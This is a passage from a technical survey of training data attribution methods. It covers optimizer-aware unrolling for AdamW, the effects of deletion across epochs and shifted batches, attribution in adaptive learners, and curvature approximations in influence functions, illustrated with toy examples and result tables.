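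The backward pass builds the product of these matrices from the end of training. It starts with a matrix that passes on changes in the parameters and ignores changes in m and v, since these averages cannot affect the final model after the last step. As the pass moves to earlier steps, the matrix also includes how a change in m or v would have moved the parameters later. Multiplying the matrix by an example's initial changes gives the predicted shift in the final parameters. The dot product of that shift with a query's gradient is the example's score for that query, so one backward pass is enough to score all examples for any number of queries.

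AdamW-influence is a linear estimate, like the influence function, so it is rough for large changes because v depends on the squared gradient. Liu and Li, who derived the same three-part system, show that a gradient change affects m linearly but also adds a squared term to v. In the one-parameter example, the deletion lowers v̂ from 1.0 to 0.25, but the linear estimate lowers it to 0. After 100 steps, AdamW-influence predicts a shift of about −1.1 learning rates when the true shift is −0.6, so it gets the sign right, unlike the SGD formula, but overestimates the size. The squared term matters much less for an ordinary deletion, which removes far less than half of a batch gradient.

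### Cost and random masks

The combined vector is three times as long as the parameter vector, so AdamW-influence needs about three times the working memory and computation of Wang and colleagues' SGD version. The stored result for each training example stays the same size.

Neither version can run in this form on all the parameters of a language model. For GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the matrix in the backward pass would have about 46 quadrillion entries. The SGD version avoids this with random projection, which replaces the gradient's millions of coordinates with a few hundred random mixtures of them. This works because the SGD formula uses gradients only in dot products, which projection approximately preserves.

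AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, so mixing gradients across parameters destroys information needed to compute its updates. Suppose two parameters have first gradients of 1.0 and −0.1. Adam moves them equally far in opposite directions, so the two moves sum to zero. Adding the gradients first gives 0.9, which Adam would turn into a full step. Deng and colleagues instead use random masking, which keeps the gradients and moments of a random subset of parameters unmixed and ignores the rest. For language models, they average the scores from ten masks to reduce the effect of chance.

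Masking reduces accuracy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several mask sizes on three language models in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution. They trained each model for 16 AdamW updates, deleted 50 text passages one at a time, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss on 64 other passages. EK-FAC, in the last row, is an influence-function method that does not account for the optimizer.

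| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 512 coordinates per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 coordinates per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, all coordinates | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |
| EK-FAC, all coordinates | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

Liu and colleagues used all the coordinates by carrying each query's gradient backward, as Hara and colleagues had done, which avoided building the large matrix. Computing time then rises with the number of queries. Scoring 64 queries on GPT-2 took 1,137 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the smallest masks. The result, 0.845, is close to the 0.833 of Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. With small masks, AdamW-influence was barely better than EK-FAC on GPT-2, so compression can remove much of the benefit of a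 better formula. Liu and colleagues did not include the SGD formula, so their results do not isolate the value of modeling the optimizer.

### How much the correction improved the estimates

Deng and colleagues compared the two formulas in four settings, all using AdamW. They trained a small multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network (CNN) on a tenth of MNIST, continued training GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. They then carried out one-update removals for a random sample of training examples and compared the actual changes in loss with both sets of scores. The last two columns give rank correlations.

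| Setting | Examples deleted | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 200 | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | | 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| CNN, MNIST | 200 | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 50 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
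| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 50 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence was more accurate than the SGD formula in every row, but the percentage gains that Deng and colleagues report can mislead. The largest gain was 500%, for the CNN, but its correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still of little use for ranking examples. GPT-2's correlation rose by 91%, from 0.432 to 0.825, which turned a weak ranking into a good one. The perceptron at the lowest learning rate in the table gained just 10% because the SGD formula already reached 0.715.

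The low correlations at high learning rates come mainly from the straight-line approximation, which becomes less accurate as the steps get larger. Deng and colleagues split the SGD formula's error on the perceptron into the part that AdamW-influence removed and the part that remained. Optimizer mismatch made up a larger share of the error at low learning rates and for examples used near the end of training. The correction therefore matters most in training runs that are short or use low learning rates, such as fine-tuning, where the straight-line approximation works best.

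To check whether AdamW-influence was simply a better method for any optimizer, Deng and colleagues trained the two MNIST networks with SGD and repeated the comparison. This time the SGD formula was far more accurate. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, it scored 0.707 on the perceptron and 0.808 on the CNN, while AdamW-influence scored 0.047 and 0.036. This reversal is the best evidence that the gains came from matching the formula to the optimizer.

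Optimizer mismatch does less damage to estimates of an example's immediate effect. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SGD and Adam versions of in-run Data Shapley. Data Shapley values an example by its average contribution across many possible subsets of the data, and the in-run version adds up the contributions that examples make at each step of a single run. Within a single Adam run, the SGD formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured one-step effects, and the Adam version's had a correlation of more than 0.99. The paper also reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between SGD-based and Adam-based values, but those values came from separate training runs with different optimizers. That figure shows that an example can have different effects on two differently trained models, but it doesn't measure the SGD formula's error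 on a model trained with Adam.

### Whether a better formula selects better data

Developers can use attribution scores to decide which examples to train on. *LESS* (Xia et al., 2024), a selection method, compares the Adam update that an example would cause with the gradient of a target task. *OptiSelect* (2026), a study of how optimizers affect data selection, found that LESS consistently selected better data for Adam-trained models when its scores accounted for Adam.

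Deng and colleagues tested selection during training. At each step they drew a batch of candidates, estimated how much each would reduce the loss on a validation set a few steps later, and trained on the highest-scoring ones. They compared this with offline selection, which scores the data after a complete training run and then trains a new model on the best examples. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions from the Tulu 3 dataset and tested on questions from TyDi QA. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only small added matrices.

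| Selection method | Full fine-tuning, 50% kept | Full fine-tuning, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD formula, during training | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Selecting data during training with AdamW-influence gave the lowest perplexity in all four columns, and it also beat the SGD formula on Alpaca and in both MNIST settings. The reductions relative to the SGD formula were modest. The largest was about 7%, and the smallest, from 1.872 to 1.859, is within the variation between runs. The comparison did not include a model trained on randomly selected data, so it doesn't measure how much selection helped overall.

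Looking further ahead did not always improve the selection. For the perceptron, the best results came from looking 5 steps ahead at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Looking further ahead includes more of an example's effect but adds more approximation error, which builds up faster at higher learning rates.

Other experiments are less conclusive. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then retrained it without the lowest-scoring examples. With Adam and Adam-based scores, accuracy was 87.2% after removing the lowest-scoring 20% and 86.8% after removing a random 20%. With SGD and SGD-based scores, the figures were 82.3% and 77.1%. They take the lower accuracy under SGD as evidence for optimizer-aware scores. But the SGD models were less accurate whichever examples were removed, and the SGD scores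 improved more on random removal than the Adam scores did. Each set of scores also matched its own optimizer, so the experiment does not test what happens when they differ.

Accounting for Adam also does not guarantee a good selection. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, fine-tuned two language models on 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared methods for selecting that 5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 58.7% of the test problems after training on data selected by LESS, which accounts for Adam, and 61.0% after training on a random selection. For Llama 3.2-3B, LESS was slightly better than random, at 30.1% against 29.5%. The paper's own score, which starts from a single plain gradient step, did best on both models, with 63.6% and 31.3%. Because this score and LESS differ in more than their treatment of the optimizer, the results do not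 show that modeling Adam was harmful, only that other choices in a selection method can matter more.

### What the corrected formula leaves out

AdamW-influence covers weight decay, both moments and the changing learning rate, but not gradient clipping, which many developers use to prevent sudden large updates. If the length of the whole batch gradient exceeds a limit, clipping scales the gradient down to that limit before the optimizer uses it. Deng and colleagues clipped gradients at a length of 1.0 in their Llama runs, but their derivation has no term for clipping.

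With clipping, deleting an example can change the update of a parameter for which the example's own gradient is zero. Suppose the batch gradient for two parameters is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clipping to length 1 scales it to (0.6, 0.8). If the deleted example contributed (0, 4), the remaining gradient is (3, 0), which clipping scales to (1, 0). The first parameter's gradient rises from 0.6 to 1, but a formula without clipping would predict no immediate change in that parameter's update. Adding a clipping term would be difficult with random masks, because the scaling depends on all the coordinates, including those the mask leaves out.

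The size of this error depends on how often the Llama gradients exceeded the limit, which Deng and colleagues do not report. The lower Llama correlations therefore may not come from the straight-line approximation alone. Training in these runs also would have ended at about two thirds of the listed learning rate, because the schedule raises the rate gradually over the first 100 steps, but 512 examples in batches of 8 give only 64 steps.

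Under AdamW, the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing the example. Suppose a model stores a separate vector of parameters for each input word, and one word appears in only one training example. Only that example produces a gradient for the word's vector. Halving the example's weight halves both m and the square root of v, so Adam's steps on that vector stay the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. The same is true for any reduction short of complete removal. AdamW-influence measures the response to a very small reduction, so it attributes almost none of the vector's movement to the example. But removing the example would leave the vector where it started, except for weight decay. The SGD formula would at least give a nonzero effect, because under SGD the vector's movement is proportional to the example's weight.

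## Removals that change the later data: repeated epochs, shifted batches and adaptive learners

Even with the right formula for AdamW, unrolling assumes that training without the example would have used the same later data. This is true if the example is removed from only one update, but a real removal takes it out of every epoch and may shift other examples into different batches. If the model helps to produce its own training data, the removal also changes the data it produces.

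### Deleting an example from every epoch

When training runs for several epochs, Hara and colleagues separately estimate the effect of removing an example from each update in which it appears, then add up the estimates. *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this sum is biased because the removals interact.

The interaction appears in the toy model that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each example. Over two epochs of training on 10 and then 2, the model moves to 5, 3.5, 6.75 and finally 4.375. Deleting only the first occurrence of 10 changes the final value by −0.625, and deleting only the second changes it by −1.625. These changes sum to −2.25, but deleting both occurrences leaves only the 2s, and the run ends at 1.5, a change of −2.875.

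The discrepancy arises at the third step, when the first deletion has already put the altered run 2.5 below the original. If the second 10 is still in the data, both runs move halfway toward it and the gap halves. If it has been deleted too, the altered run stays where it is, so the gap doesn't shrink.

Shi and colleagues add a term for this. At a step whose batch contains the example z, they update the estimated shift d by

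d ← (I − ηH) × d + (η/B) × H_z × d + (η/B) × ∇ℓ(z, θ),

where H is the Hessian of the whole batch and H_z is the Hessian of z alone. At all other steps, only the first term applies. The middle term is the new one, and it cancels z's share of the batch's curvature. In the toy run, it gives the exact answer of −2.875, because the loss is quadratic.

An exact derivative with respect to the example's weight would miss the interaction. If both 10s have weight w, the toy run ends at 1.5 + 3.5w − 0.625w². The slope at w = 1 is 2.25, so linear extrapolation gives a change of −2.25 for complete removal, the same as the sum of the effects of the separate deletions.

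Shi and colleagues tested the new term on three small classification tasks with 400 training examples each: census records (Adult), newsgroup posts and two MNIST digits. They compared the estimates with the results of retraining that left out one example but kept the recorded batches. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of examples two rankings put in the same order.

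| Data | Network, simple sum | Network, with new term | Logistic regression, simple sum | Logistic regression, with new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| Newsgroups | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.909 | 0.969 |
| MNIST | 0.401 | 0.406 | 0.974 | 0.985 |

For the networks, the typical error fell by 17% on average, mostly because of a 41% drop on MNIST, but the rankings barely improved. The same method ranks examples almost perfectly for logistic regression, so most of the networks' ranking error must have other causes.

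The term matters more in long runs. Shi and colleagues trained a network on the newsgroup posts for 40 epochs and measured the overlap between the estimated and true top tenths of the examples (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either). With the simple sum, the overlap fell from 0.82 at epoch 2 to below 0.7 at epoch 38, while adding the new term kept it above 0.8. But they chose to show the training settings with the most pronounced difference, and in their main comparison on the same data, the overlap was only 0.14 without the term and 0.16 with it.

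TracIn does not account for how later training steps change an example's effect, and its Kendall's tau on MNIST fell from 0.82 after 4 epochs to −0.15 after 32. Wang and colleagues' version of unrolling still reached 0.67 after 32 epochs, and 0.70 with the new term.

The training log contains all the information required for the correction, but calculating it takes a lot of compute. Because the new term differs for each example, the examples can't share one backward pass through training. Each requires its own, which multiplies the compute by roughly the number of training examples. To reduce this, Shi and colleagues suggest applying the term only in early epochs or only to the last layers. For a handful of examples, repeating the run without each one in turn may be simpler, and it avoids the straight-line approximation.

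### Deletions that move other examples into different batches

Training code usually cuts the shuffled data into batches of a fixed size. Deleting one example then moves every later example forward by one place. Suppose the data are 2, 8, 4, 6, 0 and 10, in batches of two, and the toy model moves halfway toward the mean of each batch. There are several ways to remove the 8:

| Treatment of the 8 | Batches | Final model | Change |
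|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | (2, 8), (4, 6), (0, 10) | 4.375 | |
| Set its weight to zero, still divide by 2 | (2, –), (4, 6), (0, 10) | 3.875 | −0.5 |
| Set its weight to zero, divide by 1 | (2, –), (4, 6), (0, 10) | 4 | −0.375 |
| Delete it, keep the short last batch | (2, 4), (6, 0), (10) | 6.125 | +1.75 |
| Delete it, drop the short last batch | (2, 4), (6, 0) | 2.25 | −2.125 |

Zero-weighting lowers the result, as expected from removing a large number. Deletion raises it by 1.75, because the 10 ends up alone in the last batch and has its full effect on the model. If the code drops incomplete batches, as many programs do, it also removes the 10. These larger changes are poor evidence of the 8's own effect, since deleting the 2 instead would have shifted the last four numbers in the same way.

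A short last batch can also disrupt real training. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (2022) describes retraining image classifiers after removing more and more examples. The classifiers used batch normalization, which rescales values inside them using the other examples in the batch. The retraining results spiked exactly where the final batch contained a single image.

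Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that even a tiny change in the size of the training set can shift when each example appears, so two runs with the same seed may end at very different solutions. Reshuffling makes this worse, because a shuffling routine given one fewer item usually returns a different order even with the same seed. An attribution method that predicts a small shift from the original model cannot predict such a large difference.

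Most unrolling methods estimate the effect of zero-weighting. Hara and colleagues, for example, still divide by the original batch size after leaving an example out. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) likewise treats the trained model as a function of one continuous weight per example and keeps the rest of the training procedure fixed. To test such a method fairly, researchers should set the example's weight to zero when they retrain the model. If they delete the example from the dataset instead, they also measure the effect of changing the batches.

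Privacy researchers face the same problem when they calculate how much one person's record can affect a model. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) explains that replacing one record with another fits fixed-size shuffled batches, since the number of records stays the same. Adding or removing a record fits Poisson sampling better, because each record has an independent chance of entering each batch, so removing one leaves the others where they were. Comparing a record with a zeroed-out version works for both kinds of sampling, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) uses this comparison for several ways of forming batches.

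We can work out which batches a deletion would have produced from a log of the data order, but the log does not contain the gradients those batches would have had at the altered model's parameters. After the deletion, almost every batch differs from the recorded one, so the linear estimate has to approximate the effect of large changes at almost every step. Measuring the effect of the actual deletion, including the shifted batches, requires retraining from the point where the example first appeared. The particular shift matters much less when estimating the average effect over many data orders.

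### Learners that affect their own data

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards and trains on the results. What it learns from one experience affects its next actions, and so the data it collects. Rege's *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* separates two effects of removing an experience. In both, the experience still happens but is given zero weight, so the learner does not learn from it. Replay then trains the altered learner on the recorded later data, while conditional intervention lets it collect new data. Because the new data are random, the effect under intervention is a difference between averages over possible futures.

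For a small change in the experience's weight, the two are related by

intervention effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in a future's probability × final result after that future),

where the sum runs over all possible futures. With a fixed dataset, the probabilities do not change and the second term is zero.

A variant of Rege's example shows that replay can even get the sign wrong. A learner repeatedly chooses between two options that always pay a reward of 1. After each reward, it raises the log-odds of the chosen option by a step size divided by the probability it had of choosing that option. It starts with a ¼ probability of choosing option 1, chooses it, and the update raises that probability to ½. The second update has a step size of 1.5.

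| | With the first update | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing option 1 in round 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Final probability of option 1, if it chose option 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Final probability of option 1, if it chose option 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average final probability of option 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Replay keeps the second choice as recorded, so on average it still gives each option a weight of one half. It predicts that removing the first update raises the final probability by 0.02, to 0.52. The removal actually lowers the average final probability by 0.22, because the altered learner is less likely to choose option 1 again. The predicted and true effects have opposite signs like this only when the learning steps are large. Rege proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small and the learner never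 becomes nearly certain of its choices.

### When the log cannot identify the effect

Rege's main result is that replay cannot identify the intervention effect in general, even when the probability of every future in the original process and the replay effect along each one are known. The proof uses a learner whose state after the first round is 0, or −1 if it skips the first update. In the second round it observes 0 or 1, which becomes its final value. The probability of observing 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−γ × state)), where γ describes how the environment reacts to the learner.

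In the original process the state is 0, so the probability is ½ whatever γ is. Replay holds the observation fixed, so it always gives an effect of zero. But skipping the first update lowers the probability to 0.12 if γ is 2 and raises it to 0.88 if γ is −2. The two environments produce identical logs, so no amount of logged data from the original process can distinguish them.

An analyst who knows the update rule and the probability of each action can recover the effect if the learner influences its future data only through its actions and the original learner could have produced every future that the altered learner could. The analyst weights each recorded future by its probability under the altered learner divided by its probability under the original. For example, if the altered learner would take a recorded action with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, that action multiplies the weight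 by 1.6. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the analyst does not need to know them.

This result holds over the full distribution of possible futures, but a single training run shows only one of them. The weights are also products over all later actions, so they can become extremely uneven in a long training run. The method fails if the environment responds to the learner in an unrecorded way, for instance if an engineer privately tests the current model and picks its next tasks based on the results.

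A compromise is to let the altered learner affect the data for a limited number of rounds and then hold the data process fixed. Rege derives a bound on the resulting error, which depends on how strongly the change persists in the learner, how much the environment reacts, and how much the final results vary. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) adapts TracIn to reinforcement learning and also uses a short window. It scores recent experiences by their effect on a nearby version of the model, so its scores do not estimate an experience's effect on all later training.

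How much of the true effect replay misses in practice depends on how the data are produced. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated robots that learned from three users' corrections over several sessions. They then removed one user and reran the whole deployment to find the true effect, which they could do because the users were computer programs. For replay, they repeated the remaining training sessions in their original order with the recorded corrections.

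Replay worked when users corrected the robot by taking full control. In both a delivery task and a robot-arm task, the resulting robot differed from the true one by about 0.9 times the variation between reruns with different training seeds. The removed user had changed the robot that the other users corrected, but this had little effect on what they taught it. Mixing the remaining corrections together and retraining in one pass did worse in the delivery task, where the difference was 1.3 times the seed variation. Pathak and Krishna got the same figure when they had every user correct the starting robot, before anyone else had trained it, so the error came mainly from losing the order of training.

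Replay failed when users only nudged the robot. If a nudge moved an action 30% of the way toward the user's choice, the recorded correction was still 70% the robot's own action, which the removed user had helped to shape. The replayed robot then differed from the true robot, the one produced by a rerun without that user, by 1.5 times the seed variation in the delivery task and 1.7 times in the arm task. Recalculating the other users' corrections from the logged nudges removed only part of the error, because the removed user had also changed which situations the others corrected. None of the tested methods recovered the true robot. With real people, a rerun would require the remaining users to repeat weeks of corrections.

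## Approximate curvature in influence functions for large models

An influence function doesn't need a record of training, but it needs the inverse Hessian, which nobody can compute for a large network. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, which take up 4 million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take about 10²⁷ operations, roughly the cube of the number of parameters. Even with enough memory to hold the matrix, ten thousand processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about three years.

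Influence scores can be computed from the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, without computing the full inverse. This product is a vector with one entry per parameter, and its dot product with each training example's gradient gives that example's score. Practical methods approximate the vector or replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix, and each shortcut adds its own error.

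### How damping changes a ranking

Nearly all of these methods add damping, which can change the order of the scores. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first component of a gradient by 1 and the second by 100. The query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (2, 0) and example B's is (0, 0.1).

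| Damping | Multiplier, steep direction | Multiplier, flat direction | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.010 |

Without damping, B scores five times as high as A. Damping of 0.1 raises A's curvature from 1 to 1.1 and B's from 0.01 to 0.11. This barely changes A's score but cuts B's by about 90%, so A ranks first. With much stronger damping, the curvature stops mattering. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the score then reduces to plain gradient similarity.

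Which ranking is correct depends on how long the model trains. Suppose an example contributes the same gradient at every step and the learning rate is η. After K steps, its effect in a direction with curvature h is its gradient multiplied by

[1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h.

After 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the multipliers are 1.0 and 9.5, so A has the larger effect, as it does with damping of 0.1. B overtakes A after about 220 steps. In a very long run, the multipliers reach 1 and 100, their values without damping.

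### The Gauss–Newton matrix

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) writes the Hessian as the sum of two matrices. The first, the Gauss–Newton matrix, combines the first derivatives of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss. The second multiplies the outputs' second derivatives by the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. This gradient is close to zero when the predictions are nearly right. Most methods drop the second matrix to avoid negative eigenvalues.

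The Gauss–Newton approximation can give the curvature the wrong sign. For example, a model with one parameter θ and output θ² has the loss ½(θ² − 4)² when the label is 4. At θ = 1, the Gauss–Newton term is (2θ)² = 4. The omitted term is the prediction error, 1 − 4 = −3, times the output's second derivative, 2, which gives −6. The true curvature is therefore 4 − 6 = −2. At θ = 2, the model fits the label, so the omitted term is zero and the approximation equals the true curvature, 16. The approximation is thus most accurate for models that fit their training data closely.

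*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which presents an attribution method for models that process images and text, tested the full Hessian with an iterative solver called conjugate gradients. The solver repeatedly ran into negative curvature and stopped early. The Gauss–Newton matrix behaved better, but its equations were still too hard to solve at the scale the researchers needed.

### Solvers that stop early

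LiSSA finds the required vector without building a matrix. Let v be the query's gradient, G the Gauss–Newton matrix, λ the damping and α a step size. The method starts with a guess x and repeats

x ← x − α × [(G + λI) × x − v].

The bracket measures how far x is from solving the equation. LiSSA estimates G × x from a new random batch at each iteration and averages several runs to reduce the noise. It would reach the exact answer for G with enough iterations, but that can take thousands.

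The update is gradient descent on a quadratic function, so it is slow in flat directions for the same reason training is. In the two-direction example, 100 iterations from zero with a step size of 0.1 and no damping give multipliers of 1.0 and 9.5 instead of 1 and 100. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J iterations with step size α adds damping of about 1/(αJ), which is 0.1 here. Someone who sets the damping to zero but stops this early therefore still ranks A first.

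### Separate layers and Kronecker factors

EK-FAC replaces the full curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert. It first ignores all interactions between layers, although changes in two layers can affect the outputs in similar ways. The matrix for a single layer can still be too large to invert, since a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights and a curvature matrix with 256 trillion entries. K-FAC, which EK-FAC builds on, approximates that matrix with two 4,000 × 4,000 matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Together they have 32 million entries.

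This saving depends on treating inputs and output gradients as independent. A weight's gradient on an example is its input times the gradient at its output. Suppose the input and the output gradient are both 2 on one example and both 0 on another. The average squared gradient, which stands in for the curvature, is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. K-FAC instead averages the squared inputs and the squared output gradients separately, which gives 2 for each, and multiplies them to get 4.

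EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which restores the 8. It cannot correct the directions if they are wrong. Convolutional layers require further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image. Unlike LiSSA, EK-FAC has no setting that uses more computation to get closer to the exact answer.

### Random projection in TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced together with the LDS, shrinks the gradients instead. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values, so attribution resembles attribution for logistic regression with each example's gradient as its input. It then uses random projection to reduce each gradient to k coordinates, so the formula for estimating the effect of leaving out an example needs only a k × k matrix. With k = 2,048, that matrix has about 4 million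 entries. TRAK also averages scores over several trained models.

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) calculated how much error each step adds, treating the change at an exactly retrained minimum as the true effect. They compared an example's influence on itself with its influence on an unrelated test example. The straight-line step can produce an error as large as the influence itself. The leave-one-out formula adds an error smaller by a factor of about the square root of the number of training examples, which is negligible in a large dataset.

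Projection shrinks large influences more than small ones. If TRAK keeps k coordinates for a model with d parameters, an example's influence on itself shrinks in proportion to k/d, but its influence on an unrelated example shrinks only in proportion to √(k/d). Keeping a quarter of the coordinates therefore divides an example's influence on itself by four and its influence on an unrelated example by two.

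Tong and colleagues checked this on a three-class problem with 200 parameters. The table shows the 5th percentile of self-influence divided by the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated examples. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap.

| Version of the influence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Straight-line outputs | 1.49 |
| Straight-line outputs and leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
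| TRAK, k = 75% of the parameters | 1.42 |
| TRAK, k = 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK, k = 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 10% | 0.42 |

The straight-line step made the self-influences 60% to 80% too large at these percentiles but still separated the groups. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate very influential examples from unimportant ones without reproducing the exact ranking. Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, gave qualitatively similar results.

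For GPT-2, 2,048 coordinates are less than 0.002% of the parameters, far below any ratio in the simulation. This does not prove that TRAK fails on GPT-2, because the number of coordinates it needs also depends on how strong the signal in the data is, and the main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks.

### Segment averages in SOURCE

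*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a form of unrolling that requires less computation. It divides the training run into segments and assumes that the distributions of gradients and Hessians stay constant within each one. Within each segment, the long product of different matrices then becomes a power of one average matrix, and the sum over steps takes the form of the multiplier in the two-direction example. In the experiments, SOURCE needed only six saved versions of the model instead of one per step, and it used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature.

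Like full unrolling, SOURCE does not assume that training has converged, and it can separate the effects of data from different training stages. Bae, Lin and colleagues found that it predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. However, it ignores any change in curvature within a segment. Shorter segments would reduce this error but require more saved models and more curvature estimates, and the errors of EK-FAC would remain.

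### Whether better curvature brings estimates closer to retraining

Hong and colleagues tested the shortcuts one at a time on networks small enough for exact calculation. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 pixels square. For each setting, they trained 50 models on each of 100 random halves of the data, or about 5,000 runs. The LDS generally fell with each shortcut. The full Hessian scored about as high as the Gauss–Newton matrix or higher. Treating layers separately generally scored lower, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC.

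The table shows how much each shortcut contributed to the total drop in LDS for an eight-layer network. The negative entry marks a slight improvement.

| Shortcut | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

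Dropping the remainder from the Hessian did the most damage early in training, when prediction errors were still large. At 10 epochs, this step caused only 3.5% of the numerical error in the curvature calculation but 72% of the drop in LDS, so numerical error alone is a poor guide to how much an approximation lowers LDS. The differences between the methods shrank as the models converged and were larger in deeper models.

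Hong and colleagues used no damping but discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 in magnitude. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that low-curvature directions can be important. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they restricted the influence calculation to directions above curvature thresholds ranging from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Keeping only the highest-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. The LDS also kept rising after their solver had converged in the high-curvature directions, because it was still improving in the low-curvature ones.

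The ASTRA solver combines LiSSA's repeated corrections with EK-FAC. It starts from the EK-FAC answer, measures how far that answer is from solving the Gauss–Newton equation, and uses EK-FAC to choose the next correction. This speeds progress in flat directions, so ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

With the same damping, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings, which included regression, image classification and GPT-2 fine-tuning. The gain was largest for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where the LDS was 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ASTRA scores averaged over models with different seeds. In many settings, ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 with a single model and 0.6 with averaging.

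ASTRA's extra iterations remove the errors caused by treating layers separately and using Kronecker factors, because they correct the estimate using the full Gauss–Newton matrix. They do not restore the part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton omits or make the model converge to a single minimum, and the user must still choose the damping.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much hyperparameter choices matter. They tested influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and LoGra, another projection method, on two image classifiers and GPT-2, and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 50 retrained models. For influence functions with a conjugate-gradient solver, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

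This seems to conflict with the finding that flat directions are important, since damping suppresses them. A likely explanation is that flat directions help only if the solver estimates them accurately. The conjugate-gradient solver ran for just 10 iterations by default, so damping may have suppressed directions that the solver had estimated badly.

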